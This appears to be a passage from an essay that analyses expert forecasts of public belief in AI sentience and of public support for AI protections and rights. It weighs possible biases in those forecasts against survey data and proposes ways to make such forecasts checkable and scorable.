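In 2021 and 2022, two groups of forecasters underestimated public support for giving AI moral consideration. Some of the 2025 experts came from the same circles. If they share that bias, their estimates of public belief in AI sentience, and of support for protecting AI from harm and granting it civil rights, are probably too low, and planners would have reason to raise them.

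There are also reasons to expect public belief in AI sentience to rise. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) accepts that public scepticism is high but argues that it may weaken as AI systems get better at human-like interaction. Users could form deep emotional bonds with systems that companies design to meet social needs, whereas respondents to the 2021 AIMS survey were mostly judging AI in the abstract.

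The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which has questioned thousands of people in over 70 countries, has some evidence that this is already happening. CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% had at some point felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. More people found adaptive behaviour such as unprompted questions convincing (58.3%) than statements of empathy (36.5%). But the 36.3% combines feeling understood with thinking an AI seemed conscious, and a person can feel that a chatbot understood their sadness without suspecting that it can feel sad itself.

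Experiments on more advanced AI point the other way. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports one main and four supplementary preregistered experiments, in which 3,455 people imagined meeting future systems that behaved, looked and functioned exactly like humans. On average, participants still attributed very low levels of consciousness to these systems. Caviola and Saad summarise work by Ladak and Caviola in which respondents imagined that all relevant experts regarded certain human-like AIs as definitely conscious. Most still doubted that the AIs had much subjective experience. If expert consensus doesn't persuade people in a thought experiment, even 60% belief within ten years may be an optimistic forecast. However, people are poor judges of how they would react to something they have never met, and they may respond differently to an AI companion they live with than to one they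 imagine.

People's history with animals gives reason to expect both acceptance and denial of AI consciousness. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) uses this history to identify psychological, social and economic influences on how people see AI. Krawczyk, in the newsletter *Weekly Psych Update*, recounts the paper's comparison of dogs and pigs. Both are intelligent, but people sympathise much more with dogs, which they keep as pets, than with pigs, which they eat. By analogy, people might accept an AI companion as conscious but never an equally sophisticated accounting system. Krawczyk reports that Caviola, Sebo and Birch expect any acceptance to be slow and partial, and think lasting denial is possible.

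Forecasting public sympathy requires predicting what jobs the first digital minds will do. If businesses come to rely on their unpaid work, many people will have a financial reason to deny that digital minds have rights. We can't learn how this would affect opinion from the 2021 prediction errors, because nobody's livelihood depended on the survey answers.

It is also possible that the experts have already allowed for growing concern. Their medians for harm protection and civil rights, 50% and 30%, look close to the 48% and 36% that Dreksler and colleagues found in 2024 when they asked the public to assume that an AI had subjective experience. But the experts were estimating the views of all citizens, and the median expert expected only 60% to believe in digital minds. If only believers supported protection, and at the 2024 rates, the totals would be

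harm protection: 0.60 × 48% ≈ 29%

civil rights: 0.60 × 36% ≈ 22%

Both are below the experts' medians, and harm protection is well below. Some people who doubt that digital minds exist would probably still protect them as a precaution, since 27% of AIMS respondents with an opinion in 2023 supported legal rights for AIs on a question that didn't mention sentience. Even so, it would be wrong to treat the experts' figures as a forecast of no change and add growth to them.

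The right size for any correction is also uncertain. One method compares odds, the share in favour divided by the share not in favour. For legal rights in 2021, the odds in the actual result were 3.4 times those in the Metaculus crowd's median forecast. Multiplying the experts' odds by 3.4 would raise their forecast for civil rights from 30% to 59% and their forecast for public belief from 60% to 84%. The survey designers' record implies a much smaller correction. Their ranges were too low by about a sixth of their width, so a 20-point range would move up by about 3 points, and a forecast of 30% would become 33%.

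The designers are the closer comparison, because most of the 2025 experts also knew the subject and two of the designers were among them. Those two had seen their earlier predictions fall short and may have already adjusted. Much of the crowd's error came from not anticipating how people would answer a particular questionnaire, and the 2025 questions didn't refer to one. Raising the forecast of public belief to 84% would also mean predicting near agreement. *AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that lasting disagreement is more likely, because nobody knows how to measure consciousness and people's economic, political and emotional interests conflict.

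AIMS results since 2021 give little support for a large upward correction either. The clearest changes were increases in feeling threatened and in support for a ban, while several measures of sympathy stayed level or fell. Forecasters also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem in 2025. A small increase in the estimates for protection from harm is defensible because people have repeatedly favoured protecting AIs from cruelty. For belief and civil rights, the better response to the 2021 errors is to keep the experts' medians and add a range of at least 25 to 30 points on either side.

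### Making the forecasts checkable

The experts' estimates depend on a ten-year period that starts with the first digital mind, which may be impossible to date. If philosophers and scientists still disagree about which system was first, they will also disagree about when the ten years ended. Using a calendar date would solve this, as would using an event that anyone can verify, such as a government granting an AI system a specified legal protection. However, forecasts that depend on an event can't be scored if it never happens.

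Forecasts also need to define the population. Caviola and Saad's "citizens" include people in every country that has digital minds, and the experts expected the United States and China to produce most of those minds. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If 70% of Americans and 40% of Chinese people believed in digital minds, the combined figure would be 46%, so an expert who correctly predicted American opinion but thought only of Americans would be 24 points too high. Actual differences between cultures may be larger than the 30 points in this example. CIP asked people whether they would always see AI as a machine without consciousness, and agreement ranged from about 20% in southern Europe to over 90% in Arabic-speaking regions.

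A checkable forecast would specify the exact question, which answers count, how to treat people with no opinion and where the sample comes from. "Support for legal rights in the main sample of the next AIMS survey, as a share of those with an opinion" meets these conditions, whereas "public support for AI rights" is vague enough that a forecaster could claim success with any figure from 25% to 50%.

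Caviola and Saad recommend adding short-term questions that researchers can compare with results, such as whether digital-mind rights will become politically salient within two years. Researchers would need to define "salient", perhaps as having a place in a major party's platform. Caviola and Saad also suggest letting experts give ranges or full probability distributions, which would let researchers measure calibration. Caviola told PRISM that the plan is to repeat the survey and follow the trends. Researchers will also need to survey the public to check the experts' predictions, since repeating the expert survey will only show whether experts change their minds.

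Scoring such forecasts against persistence would separate insight into change from knowledge of the last result:

skill = 1 − (expert's error ÷ persistence error)

An expert who had predicted 64% support for the ban in 2024 would have missed by 2 points. Persistence, which repeats the last survey's result, would have missed by 4.5 points, so the expert's skill score would have been 0.56. A score of zero means the expert did only as well as persistence, and a negative score means the expert did worse.

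This score is unreliable on a single question, because persistence can be almost exactly right by luck, which would make any expert look bad by comparison. Averaging the errors over many questions before dividing would be better. Even then, opinion moves so little in a year or two that sampling error would hide most of the difference between a good forecaster and one who simply predicts no change. Forecasts five or ten years ahead would be a better test of skill, and experts could record them now for the existing AIMS questions, along with estimates for the surveys in between.
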